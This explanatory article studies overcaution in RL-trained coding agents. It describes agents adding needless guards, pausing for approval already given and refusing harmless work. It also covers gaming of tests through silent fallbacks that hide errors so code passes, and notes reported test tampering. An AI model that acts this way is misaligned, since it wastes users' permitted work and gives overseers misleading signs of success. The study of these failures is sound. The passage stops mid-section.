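# Asymmetric penalties and overcaution in coding agents trained by reinforcement learning

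## What does it mean for a coding agent to be overcautious?

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that does programming work with little supervision. If someone asks it to fix a login bug, it reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has a fix or gets stuck. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a help page for its agent Codex, describes this as a loop in which the program calls the model, carries out the actions in the model's output, and calls the model again. The user can watch, redirect the work or step away, as Anthropic's *Best practices* notes of its agent, Claude Code.

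Many programmers complain that coding agents take too many precautions. An extreme example is a short function that looks up the price of an item in a shop's database.

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.query("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Could not read price; returning 0")
        return 0
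```

The `try` block holds code that might fail, and `except Exception` catches nearly any error (called an exception) that the code raises. If nothing catches an exception, the program stops and reports where the error occurred. Here, the function instead writes a line to a log and returns 0.

A silent fallback is code that catches an error and returns a made-up default, so that the failure goes unnoticed. For example, a function that looks up a price might return zero whenever the lookup fails. The rest of the program then gets the same zero whether the item is free, the connection dropped for a second, the item doesn't exist, or the programmer misspelt the table's name and the function has never worked. Meanwhile, the shop may be charging nothing for its stock. The forum post *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, which gives a similar example, adds that the version with error handling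 is more likely to pass tests than a plain one, "but only because it fails silently". Whether it passes depends on the test. A test that compares the result with a known price would still expose the misspelt table name, but one that runs the checkout from end to end and looks only for a crash would not.

Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, gave the complaint its best-known wording when he wrote on X that October that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. He suspected that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, was the cause, but said he did not know what the labs were doing in it. A second post showed an absurdly careful function for dividing two numbers, and amused readers quoted its line "Division succeeded without known trauma". One reader asked to see the prompt behind it, and another wondered whether the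 model was being sarcastic. The function is better taken as a caricature than as a measurement. But another reply described models inserting fake values so that a function could never fail, which is the same fault as in the price function.

### Four behaviours under one name

People call coding agents overcautious for at least four behaviours, including going too far to avoid exceptions. These behaviours may not share a cause.

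Defensive code is the kind of overcaution Karpathy was mocking. It includes silent fallbacks and milder habits, such as checking that a value exists when nothing could have removed it. The milder habits waste a little running time and the reader's attention. A silent fallback is worse because the program returns a wrong answer that nobody notices, instead of crashing and prompting someone to fix the bug.

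Agents also produce oversized patches (sets of proposed edits). Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, needless abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes related habits in a later model, which sometimes fixes nearby code that the task didn't mention or commits more test files than the change warrants. Over-editing is the narrower term for changing more existing code than a fix requires. Whether all this counts as caution is debatable, and Anthropic's own heading for it is "Overeagerness". It belongs with the other behaviors in this section because reviewers have to read the extra code, and tests can pass without revealing it.

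Excess checking takes extra time and computing power but doesn't change the finished code. For example, an agent reruns tests that have just passed, or runs a project's entire test suite after changing one label. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may run broader tests than a small task requires. Making backups can also be overcautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* lists "defensive git-branch backups", which are spare copies of the project's state, among unrequested actions.

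Finally, some agents stop when they should carry on. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes asks "Shall I apply this?" about a step that the original request already covered, and OpenAI has a troubleshooting entry for "unnecessary approval pauses". Outright refusals are the extreme case, and some of them come from safety classifiers, which are filters separate from the agent that screen requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still block harmless coding work. The question "Does this program compile without errors?" is more likely to trigger them than a question about whether the program has bugs, and a reward for passing tests is very unlikely to be the cause.

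An agent can show one of these behaviours without the others. Anthropic faults Opus 4.6 for over-engineering code, but the model may also delete files or overwrite a team's shared version history unless the user tells it to ask first.

### Which precautions are worth taking

Many guards belong in a program. Code should check a date that a customer types in, because the customer can type anything, but repeating the check on the validated date three functions later does nothing. Anthropic makes roughly this distinction when it advises users to have the model validate data at "system boundaries", meaning user input and outside services, and trust the program's internal code elsewhere.

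Overcaution means taking precautions that do more harm than they can be expected to prevent. That harm includes any burden on anyone, such as the reviewer's time, the running time, the added complexity, and the bug that a fallback masks. Suppose a check takes a reviewer one minute to read and guards against a fault that has a one in ten thousand chance of wasting an hour of somebody's time. The check saves about a third of a second on average, so adding it is overcautious. If the chance were one in twenty, it would save three minutes on average, and leaving it out would be careless.

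The check's code is the same in both cases, so counting `try` blocks cannot measure overcaution without some idea of how likely each fault is and how much damage it would do.

The other behaviours need the same test. Pausing for confirmation takes little time and can prevent harm when an agent is about to drop a database table or send a message that other people will see. Anthropic lists both as actions that warrant confirmation. Checking can also be useful. OpenAI tells users that Codex does better work when it can verify its results, and recommends giving it the means to do so.

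### What the training rewards

A language model first learns to imitate text, including a lot of human-written code. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a review of 2025 excerpted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy described training against automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage that year, with math and code puzzles as examples.

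The usual automatic check for code is a set of unit tests. A unit test runs one piece of a program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer, for instance checking that `add(2, 3)` gives 5. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, and is typically 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. A visible failure is one that affects the reward, such as a crash or a failed test. Hidden problems, such as review time or a masked bug, don't affect it.

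One common way to turn such scores into training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ is compared with the rewards $r$ of the whole group to give its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Say a model makes eight attempts and six pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every passing attempt gets an advantage of about 0.58 and every failing one about −1.73. A clean four-line fix and a passing attempt with forty lines of needless guards both get 0.58. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't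 push the model in any direction, even if some of the attempts were bloated.

The most popular explanation of overcaution is that training punishes buggy code heavily and redundant checks lightly, if at all. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* attributes the problem to training that discourages code from failing in easily detectable ways, by crashing or failing unit tests. Older models imitated human code and then learned from human ratings, and their code was often readable but broken. Newer models have to produce code that runs, and it often does, but with many checks for conditions that can't occur. Some versions of the argument add that the code must work on the first try, with no chance to debug. That part applies poorly to agents, which can run their code, read the error message and try again.

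The explanation also merges claims that need different evidence. A silent fallback can make a test pass when the code would otherwise crash, so a reward based on tests might teach a model to write one. A duplicate check on a date seldom changes a test's result, so the reward may merely fail to discourage a habit the model already had, unless the check prevents enough failures to matter. If the reward didn't teach the habit, it would have to come from another source, such as human code, the preferences of human raters or the instructions an agent receives with its task.

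### What the companies tell their users

The developers of these models publish advice on how to write those instructions, which also records faults they have noticed. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the recommended prompt for that coding model rules out broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", and requires errors to surface. The price function at the start breaks all of these rules. Under the same prompt, the model must not end its turn by asking for clarification unless something truly blocks the work, but it must stop immediately and ask if files change unexpectedly while it is working.

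Anthropic's sample instructions for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 forbid adding error handling "for scenarios that can't happen" and cleaning up code around a bug fix. Anthropic includes much the same text in its guide to the later Fable 5, to discourage unrequested tidying when the model runs at higher effort settings.

OpenAI's newer advice focuses more on tests and questions than on error handling. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suggests telling the model not to write tests for small, reversible changes if the tests would only mirror the code, and not to add warnings or approval steps "due to hypothetical risk". OpenAI says the model asks more questions because it was designed to be a better collaborator, and a collaborator asks when the answer could change the result. If so, OpenAI wanted at least some of the pausing but got a bit too much of it. Anthropic also still reports overcaution, listing "caution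 that builds up" among the differences between Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and earlier models.

Anthropic reports that when users tell Fable 5.1 to report unrelated problems instead of fixing them, and to keep new tests in proportion, unrequested additions and test code "drop substantially" with no measurable change in task success. This is decent evidence that the extra work did little for the task as Anthropic scored it, but weaker evidence that it was worthless, because a guard against a rare fault might never affect such a score.

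Some excess caution comes from users' own prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, so old instructions to add a verification step now cause "over-verification". Deleting them saves tokens with no loss in quality. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. He explains that some of the old rules were meant to prevent worst cases, such as deleted files, and that newer models can rely more on judgement.

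Anthropic warns that its recommended text for stopping needless requests for permission can also make the model less likely to ask when a request is ambiguous, and tells developers to check that trade-off on their own tasks. A reader of *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* proposed a gentler remedy for silent fallbacks, which is to let the model finish, then have it review its changes and replace each placeholder value with a descriptive error. In that reader's experience, models often fail to follow all of their instructions while writing but can spot and correct the lapses afterwards.

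## Why would punishing visible failures but not hidden costs produce overcaution?

Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the chance of a failure by $d$, and the failure would do harm $L$. On average the precaution prevents $d \cdot L$ of harm, so it is worth taking when

$$d \cdot L > c.$$

Judge Learned Hand proposed much the same comparison as a test of negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

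A training reward can get both sides of the comparison wrong. Say it deducts $R$ for a failure and only a fraction $w$ of the precaution's cost. An agent that maximises this reward takes the precaution when

$$d \cdot R > w \cdot c.$$

If $w = 0$, the cost drops out, and the agent takes every precaution that lowers the chance of failure at all.

Suppose a guard prevents one crash in every 1,000 runs, a crash wastes 10 minutes, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read the guard. The guard saves an average of 0.6 seconds per run, so adding it to a script that will run only once is overcautious. But the reviewer reads it only once, however often the program runs. After 50 runs, the average time saved equals the reading time, and after 1,000 runs it reaches 10 minutes. An agent that doesn't know how many times its code will run can't tell whether the guard is a waste of time.

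Suppose the script will run only once, and the reward deducts the full ten minutes for a crash. The agent leaves the guard out at $w = 1$ but adds it at $w = 0$, where it would add a guard even against a one-in-a-billion crash. Deducting just over 2% of the reading time ($w > 0.02$) is enough to make the agent leave this guard out. A less wasteful guard takes a larger $w$ to remove. For example, a guard against a one-in-30 crash saves 20 seconds on average and takes the same 30 seconds to read, so the agent keeps it until $w$ passes two thirds.

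The agent makes the right choices when $w = R/L$. A reward that counts half the harm of failure and half the cost of precautions therefore leads to the right choices. The agent is overcautious when $w$ is below $R/L$ and careless when $w$ is above it.

In the formula, an averted failure does no further harm. But a silent fallback replaces the failure with a wrong answer, which may do more harm. If a crash in the shop's price function wastes ten minutes and a wrong price takes two hours to trace, every crash the fallback averts loses the shop 110 minutes. If no test checks the price, the agent is still rewarded for averting the crash. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic, which calls for a clustering algorithm called the Louvain method. Agents tend to add a cruder grouping, such as alphabetical order, in case the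 algorithm fails, and the user may not notice which of the two produced the result. Goedecke's best guess is that agents learn this in reinforcement learning because code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed. If so, they are rewarded for the fallback's visible benefit but not penalized for its hidden harm.

### Useless checks and slightly useful ones

At $w = 0$, a precaution that never prevents a failure, such as the duplicate date check, has no effect on the average score, while one with even a small benefit raises it. Training should therefore make slightly useful precautions more common and leave useless ones about as common as they were before.

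How fast guards spread depends on how strongly training pushes the model towards them. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In this variant, the average push on any feature of an attempt is proportional to the covariance between that feature and the reward. For a guard that appears in half of all attempts, the covariance is $d/4$, where $d$ is the difference in average reward between attempts with and without the guard. This is zero for a useless guard and 0.00025 for the guard in the example, if one run of the program decides the reward. An equally common habit that raised the pass rate by 20 percentage points would get a push 200 times as strong as the example guard's.

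Most groups of attempts would also contain no information about such a small benefit. If unguarded code passes 999 times in 1,000, all eight attempts in a group pass 99.2% of the time, which makes every advantage zero. Groups without a signal are common in practice. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that they made up 69% of the logged groups in one training run with four attempts per group.

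An ideal maximiser would take every precaution that helps at all, but a real training run may end long before it can distinguish the benefit of guarding against a rare fault from noise. But training also shapes habits that apply across thousands of tasks. Wrapping everything in a `try` block covers many faults at once, so its $d$ is larger than that of any single guard, and a training run is more likely to reinforce it.

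The best data on how much excess checking helps come from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*. A silent fork is a step where the agent can act proportionately or excessively without changing the final outcome, such as when it decides whether to rerun a test that has just passed. They prove that an outcome reward gives no signal at such a step. In the runs they collected from a small model, 97.8% of the overcautious runs succeeded, compared with 96.5% of the others. When the instructions didn't state how much checking to do, the overcautious runs took about 1.5 times as long.

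Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward never favours extra checks. The pass rates alone don't establish this, because overcautious runs passed 1.3 percentage points more often, and the reward would have favoured the extra checks if they had caused that gap. But at 316 of the 317 forks they examined, neither choice changed the project's files, and the success test checks only those files. The gap probably has some other cause, such as overcautious runs being more common on easier tasks.

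### Why the size of the penalty means little by itself

The popular explanation says that training punishes buggy code heavily. If passing and failing are the only outcomes, "heavily" has no meaning. Let a pass earn $a$ and a failure earn $b$, with $a > b$, and let $p$ be the chance of passing. The average reward is

$$a p + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p,$$

which rises with $p$ whatever the two numbers are. A fine of 1,000 for failing ranks every way of writing code in the same order as a prize of 1 for passing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out in general which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one of them. Another is paying a bonus for reaching some intermediate state and taking it back when the agent leaves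 that state.

In GRPO, a larger penalty for failing leaves the advantages unchanged in the earlier example, where six of eight attempts pass. Changing the reward for failing from 0 to −99 lowers the mean to −24 and raises the standard deviation to 43.3, but the advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) ran into the same effect in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* when they tried to give harder problems larger rewards. The normalization cancelled the difference, so they had to apply their multiplier afterward.

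With pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives the rarer outcome in a group a larger advantage per attempt, so it can still look harsh on failure when most attempts pass. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that these advantages depend only on the share of attempts that pass. If seven of eight pass, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets 0.38, so the successes together carry as much weight as the failure. If only one of eight passes, that success gets +2.65.

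The size of the reward does matter when training includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives an attempt $y$ at task $x$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(y,x)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $R(y,x)$ is the attempt's reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing here. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten: the model gives up more of its old habits in order to pass.

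The formula gives the same factor to any two attempts that pass, so the odds of a needlessly long forty-line fix against a four-line one stay as they were in the reference model. If a guard against a chance failure, such as a dropped connection, raises the expected reward by 0.001, the guard's odds grow by a factor of $\exp(0.001/\beta)$. Matrenok and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.005 in code experiments with one of their methods. Over that range the factor falls from 7.4 to 1.2, so a guard that started in half of all attempts would end up in between 88% and 55% of them. These are the values at the optimum, which training may not reach, and some recent methods drop the KL penalty altogether.

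### What "asymmetric" can mean

The asymmetry can have an effect only if the reward omits a cost or includes a third outcome. That leaves three versions of the claim, and different evidence is relevant to each.

In one version of this explanation, $w$ is too low, so the reward penalizes needless work too little. Current agents do take needless precautions, though measurements of this can't identify the cause. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of programming tasks that differ in a single fact, so that the same precaution is warranted in one task and needless in the other. Agents took needless precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the program around it. The paper cites an observation from the risk management literature that reducing a risk has no natural stopping point, so someone has to set one by weighing cost against risk. With $w = 0$,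 the reward doesn't set one. The most direct test is to train with a penalty on needless work and see whether it decreases.

The same problem can arise when a reward scheme penalizes some failures more than others. Suppose a correct program earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a crash −1. Code that catches every error and returns a made-up value turns crashes into wrong answers, gaining a point each time without solving anything. Partial credit can have the same effect. If the reward is the share of tests passed, and a crash ends a run of ten tests with a score of zero, a default value that happens to be right in three of them earns 0.3. With more than two possible rewards, the relative gaps between them matter, and GRPO's normalization doesn't remove these differences because it cancels only a shift or rescaling of all the rewards together. Readers can check for this problem in published reward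 schemes, which list the rewards for crashes and wrong answers.

In the remaining version, the model can safely decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses points and no answer scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a threshold, which rises with the penalty. Chen and Li trained models on mathematics problems under a tight length limit. One model submitted answers to about 60% of the problems in one test set when training only rewarded correct answers, but to about 40% when a wrong answer also lost as many points as a correct one earned. It also got fewer problems right with the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise reports that training with different penalties produces models that differ in how much risk they take.

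Only stating the penalty in the prompt has much less effect, and the same paper calls leading models "penalty-blind" in that setting. *I-CALM* (2026) found that stated payoffs could change behaviour, mostly through the reward for abstaining, but that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changed almost nothing.

Refusing to answer can also do harm that training doesn't penalize. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable ones, false refusals rose substantially and accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Adding a penalty reversed much of this, and a penalty of 1 worked better than one of 0.5. The cost model predicts this effect when $w$ rises from zero, although the precaution here is refusing to answer rather than writing extra code.

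Under a pure pass/fail reward, a coding agent that stops to ask a question and gets no answer fails the tests, so it scores the same as if it had written a bad patch. Such a reward can't explain why agents pause to ask for approval they don't need. That habit needs another explanation, such as OpenAI's wish for a more collaborative model.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists have studied a closely related problem in people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay a worker who has several duties when only some of them can be measured. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

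In the model the worker divides effort between tasks and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus on measured performance. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate for basic skills, when nobody can measure the other skills, is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on other skills, respectively. The fraction, calculated from the teacher's own cost of effort, is how much effort on other skills each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1, the best rate is 1 when there is no displacement and 0.2 when each extra hour on basic skills displaces 0.8 hours on other skills. The best rate can reach zero or go negative even when the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the fraction is negative and the bonus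 should be larger than usual.

They also give a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and will divide it as the homeowner asks, but any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all the effort into speed.

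*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the argument to AI. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers, and focusing on what is measurable may make the rest worse. Wang and Huang (2026) formalized this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent has a fixed amount of effort, that training has some influence on how the agent divides it, and that the evaluation omits at least one quality the designer cares about. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits.

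Suppose reliability and readability matter equally, the reward scores only reliability, and half of the agent's motivation comes from the reward and half from its designer's real aims. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into reliability, where 50% would be best. Wang and Huang also state that an agent puts too little effort into a measured quality whenever the reward gives it less than its true weight. Their equations don't imply this. If the reward gave reliability nine tenths of its true weight, the agent would still put 78% of its effort there, because the reward gives readability no weight.

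The multitask model assumes that effort is limited, which fits overcaution rather badly. A teacher neglects creative thinking because drilling uses up the day, but a forty-line patch takes more work than a four-line one, and a pure outcome reward doesn't penalize the extra work until the agent hits a limit on time or length. The model explains well why an agent doesn't go back and tidy its code. Extra guards and reruns are better explained by the lack of a penalty for them. Guards conflict with readability because each one makes the code longer, however much effort the agent has to spare.

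The advice to weaken incentives also doesn't apply directly to standard GRPO. An employer can cut a bonus, but scaling down the reward in GRPO doesn't weaken the incentive, because normalization cancels the change. The nearest equivalents are a stronger KL penalty or a shorter training run. Both keep the model closer to its earlier behavior, which helps only if that behavior was better.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe the reverse problem. Someone who owns a machine bears any loss in its value, and may therefore use it "too cautiously" or spend too much time looking after it. They recommend countering this with a stronger incentive to produce. For coding agents, this suggests that trainers should include a neglected cost in the reward when they can measure it, as they can with running time or the number of changed lines, and use weaker incentives when they can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom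 also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Having a model finish its code and then review it for placeholder values roughly follows this advice, though the same model does both jobs.

### When heavy caution is right

A high rate of needless precautions can be optimal. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains panic attacks and other false alarms of the body by the same comparison of costs. If fleeing burns 100 calories, being caught by a lion is equivalent to losing 10,000, and fleeing always works, then an animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 alarms are false, but fleeing is still justified. Natural selection penalizes needless flight as well as being caught, because the animal burns the 100 calories each time it flees. A reward with $w = 0$ penalizes only being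 caught, so an animal shaped by it would flee from every noise.

In some programming work, a mistake can do so much damage that caution is worthwhile even when the mistake is unlikely. If dropping the wrong database would waste 500 hours, a 30-second request for confirmation saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 60,000. Caution is also worthwhile in code that accepts input from strangers. An attacker can look for the rare input that breaks it, so a fault that would occur once in a million honest uses may happen on the first day.

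Uncertainty can also justify a precaution. An agent that can't tell whether it is writing a throwaway script or part of a payment system may reasonably take the precautions a payment system would need. Nesse notes that better information reduces false alarms without any loss of safety, so an agent should stop taking a precaution once it learns that the danger is absent. In *ParanoiaEval*, agents took needless precautions even though the instructions or project files contained the fact that made them needless, such as that the program could regenerate the data at risk. Uncertainty is a weak justification for those precautions unless the agent hadn't read the relevant file.

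The smoke detector argument doesn't apply to silent fallbacks, because Nesse assumes in his calculation that the response protects completely. A silent fallback allows the harm and suppresses the warning about it.

Real faults that the tests never trigger also pose a problem for the theory, because they make the benefit $d$ smaller in training than in use. A guard against a full disk may be worth having on a server, but if no test ever fills the disk, the guard has no benefit in training. An outcome reward then treats it like a duplicate check on a date, so a reward that doesn't penalize needless guards can also fail to teach the ones a program needs.

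## Do training rewards pay a program for hiding its errors?

Some published reward schemes do, because they score a wrong answer above a crash.

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a reward of −1.0 to a program that didn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashed, −0.3 to one that failed a test and 1.0 to one that passed every test. A program that catches its own crash and returns a wrong value therefore gets −0.3 instead of −0.6. A program can't hide a compile error this way, because it never starts.

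Catching errors also doesn't lower the reward when the program works. Suppose 50% of a model's programs pass, 20% crash and 30% return wrong answers. Their average reward is 0.29. If the model wraps every program in a `try` block that returns a default, the crashes become wrong answers and the average rises to 0.35, though the model solves no more problems. To gain as much by solving more problems, it would have to turn about one in 22 of all its programs from a wrong answer into a pass.

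*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used the same four values in a system called PPOCoder, and added a KL penalty and a bonus for resembling a reference solution. Part of that bonus is the share of the reference's syntax that also appears in the model's program. Wrapping extra code around a good match reduces that share little or not at all.

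Both schemes are old, and the improved model that Le and colleagues released was tiny by current standards, at 770 million parameters. But at least two schemes from 2026 still rank a wrong output above a crash.

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) give a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. They award the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. A program that crashes can therefore raise its score from 0.2 to 0.6 by catching the error and printing "0", even if it passes no tests. This score makes up 60% of the total reward, and the rest comes from a security scanner.

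*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write faster code. A program that crashes gets a reward of 0.05, one with a wrong output gets 0.10, and a correct one gets between 0.15 and 1.26 depending on its speed.

| Reward scheme | Crash | Wrong output | All tests pass | Gain from hiding a crash, as a share of the gain from solving the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues; Shojaee and colleagues (test results only) | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 19% |
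| Sijwali and Saha (without the security score) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Jing and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 to 1.26 | 50% to 4% |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The designers had good reason to add these steps, since almost every attempt fails early in training and a reward that gives all failures the same score can't distinguish a near miss from gibberish. In Sijwali and Saha's benchmark runs, about a quarter of the failures were programs that printed nothing, including some that computed a value but never printed it. Crashes made up only about 5%. But replacing a crash with a wrong output earns the same reward whether the model fixed a bug or hid one.

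### How GRPO magnifies a small step

In GRPO, a difference of 0.05 in reward can count for as much as a full solution, even when the top reward is 1.26, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of attempts.

Jing and colleagues use GRPO with groups of eight but don't print its formula, so the following assumes the usual one, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write out. Suppose seven attempts crash and earn 0.05, and one returns a wrong output and earns 0.10. The mean is 0.05625 and the standard deviation about 0.01654, so the wrong output gets an advantage of

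$$\frac{0.10 - 0.05625}{0.01654} \approx 2.65.$$

Each crash gets −0.38. If the eighth attempt had matched the expert's running time and earned 1.26, its advantage would also have been 2.65. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which makes both figures 2.47. Most also add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only if it is not much smaller than 0.0165.)

The distortion shrinks when another attempt solves the task. With six crashes, one wrong output and one correct program that earns 1.0, the wrong output gets −0.24. But if the correct program is slow and earns only 0.15, the wrong output still gets +0.90. So this reward encourages hiding crashes mostly on tasks that the model can't yet solve, or can solve only with slow programs. Such tasks are common early in training. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, 43% of groups of eight contain no pass.

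Li and colleagues also tested RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing the result. With RLOO, the lone wrong output would get 0.05 and the expert-level solution 1.21, so the method wouldn't enlarge the small step.

Neither of the 2026 papers counted swallowed errors, so none of this proves that these schemes taught any model to swallow them. The model that Jing and colleagues tested had few crashes to hide. Before training, 6 of its 306 programs compiled and then crashed, and after training 8 did, while compile failures fell from 266 to 131. Sijwali and Saha evaluated each model on only 20 problems, and their best one passed at least one test on a single problem. They also report an average reward of 0.40 for a model with valid syntax in 45% of its programs, which should have earned at least 0.45 under their scheme.

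### All-or-nothing rewards

If a crash and a wrong answer both receive zero reward, hiding the crash doesn't raise the reward by itself. A silent fallback raises it only when it turns a failing program into one that passes every test, so the tests have to accept the fallback's default value wherever they reach it.

A bug report might say that a profile page crashes for users who have no photo. If the new test only checks that the page loads without crashing, a blanket `try` block and a proper fix will both pass.

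A pass-rate reward, the share of tests passed, falls in between. Li and colleagues' version scores each test separately as pass or fail, so a program that returns a wrong value on a test gets no more credit for it than one that crashes. But a program that returns a default value still gets partial credit if that value happens to be right on some of the tests.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an all-or-nothing reward for training Alibaba's Qwen models on repository tasks. The team takes a bug fix from GitHub, restores the project to its state before the fix, and scores the agent's attempt with a script that returns pass or fail. It accepts a script only if the buggy code fails and the human fix passes. The weak photo test would meet both conditions, so this check alone can't remove tests that a silent fallback would pass. The team therefore also uses a language model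 to judge whether the tests match the instructions, and monitors how agents reach their solutions. It counted seven suspicious behaviours, including tampering with tests and looking up the published fix, but swallowing errors was not among them.

Little is public about the rewards used to train the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it isn't safe to assume that they use ladders like the one from 2022 or that they use only tests. The Qwen Team scores other kinds of work with rubrics, user feedback and an agent that inspects the finished code.

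Ordinary test suites often don't run the code that handles errors. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, ran the tests of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception, including those the code itself caught. Of the 5,372 methods the tests ran, 78.6% never raised one. Among the rest, the median method raised an exception in one call out of ten. Python's own function for finding the number of days in a month raises an error if the month isn't between 1 and 12, and its tests trigger that error in 3 of 221 calls. If a method never raises an exception under test, an outcome reward neither favors nor discourages putting a `try` block around it.

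### Do agents swallow errors more than people do?

Training probably does reward programs for hiding their errors, though the evidence is thin. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran a rule-based scanner over 955 files from coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and 955 human-written files matched by language and size. The scanner found 263 cases of suppressed exceptions in the agents' files, 42% more than the 185 in the human ones. High-severity findings of all kinds were 80% more common in the agents' files, and the difference was in the same direction in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript.

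Other results from the same scan fit the theory less well. The agents' files had no more scattered fallbacks than the human files (33 against 35) and no more return values that could mean either a failure or missing data (30 against 32). If training taught agents to return made-up values, those counts should probably have been higher for agents too. In a smaller pilot, the overall rate of high-severity findings in Python was about the same for agents and people.

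Parris blames human raters, who may mark a crashing program down more than one that returns a wrong answer. Their ratings are a different training signal from automatic tests, and the scan can't distinguish the effects of the two. The scan also compares agents with people, who differ from them in many ways. Parris proposes comparing a model before and after training as the next step. Parris built the scanner to find the faults that the theory predicts, and a file in an agent's pull request may contain a lot of code written by people.

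Several studies find the opposite fault, too little error handling. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 43.1% of model-written code was less robust than the human version, often because it lacked a check for a missing value or a `try` block around file operations. CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* found gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in AI pull requests as in human ones. CodeRabbit sells code-review software, so it has an interest in the result. Its sample was 470 pull requests, according to Futurism's *Introducing Errors*.

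*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compile and runtime errors from seven models and repeatedly traces them to weak input handling and missing boundary checks. The count leaves out wrong outputs, so a program that suppressed its error and returned a default value wouldn't be counted.

These findings are compatible, because a model could easily write too many blanket `try` blocks and too few useful checks. It can write a blanket `try` block without considering what might go wrong, but to write a useful check it must know which input is dangerous and what to do about it. The studies do rule out the idea that models guard against everything.

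### Making a crash and a wrong answer worth the same

The simplest remedy is to give every failed attempt the same reward. The drawback is that the model no longer learns anything from a group in which every attempt fails.

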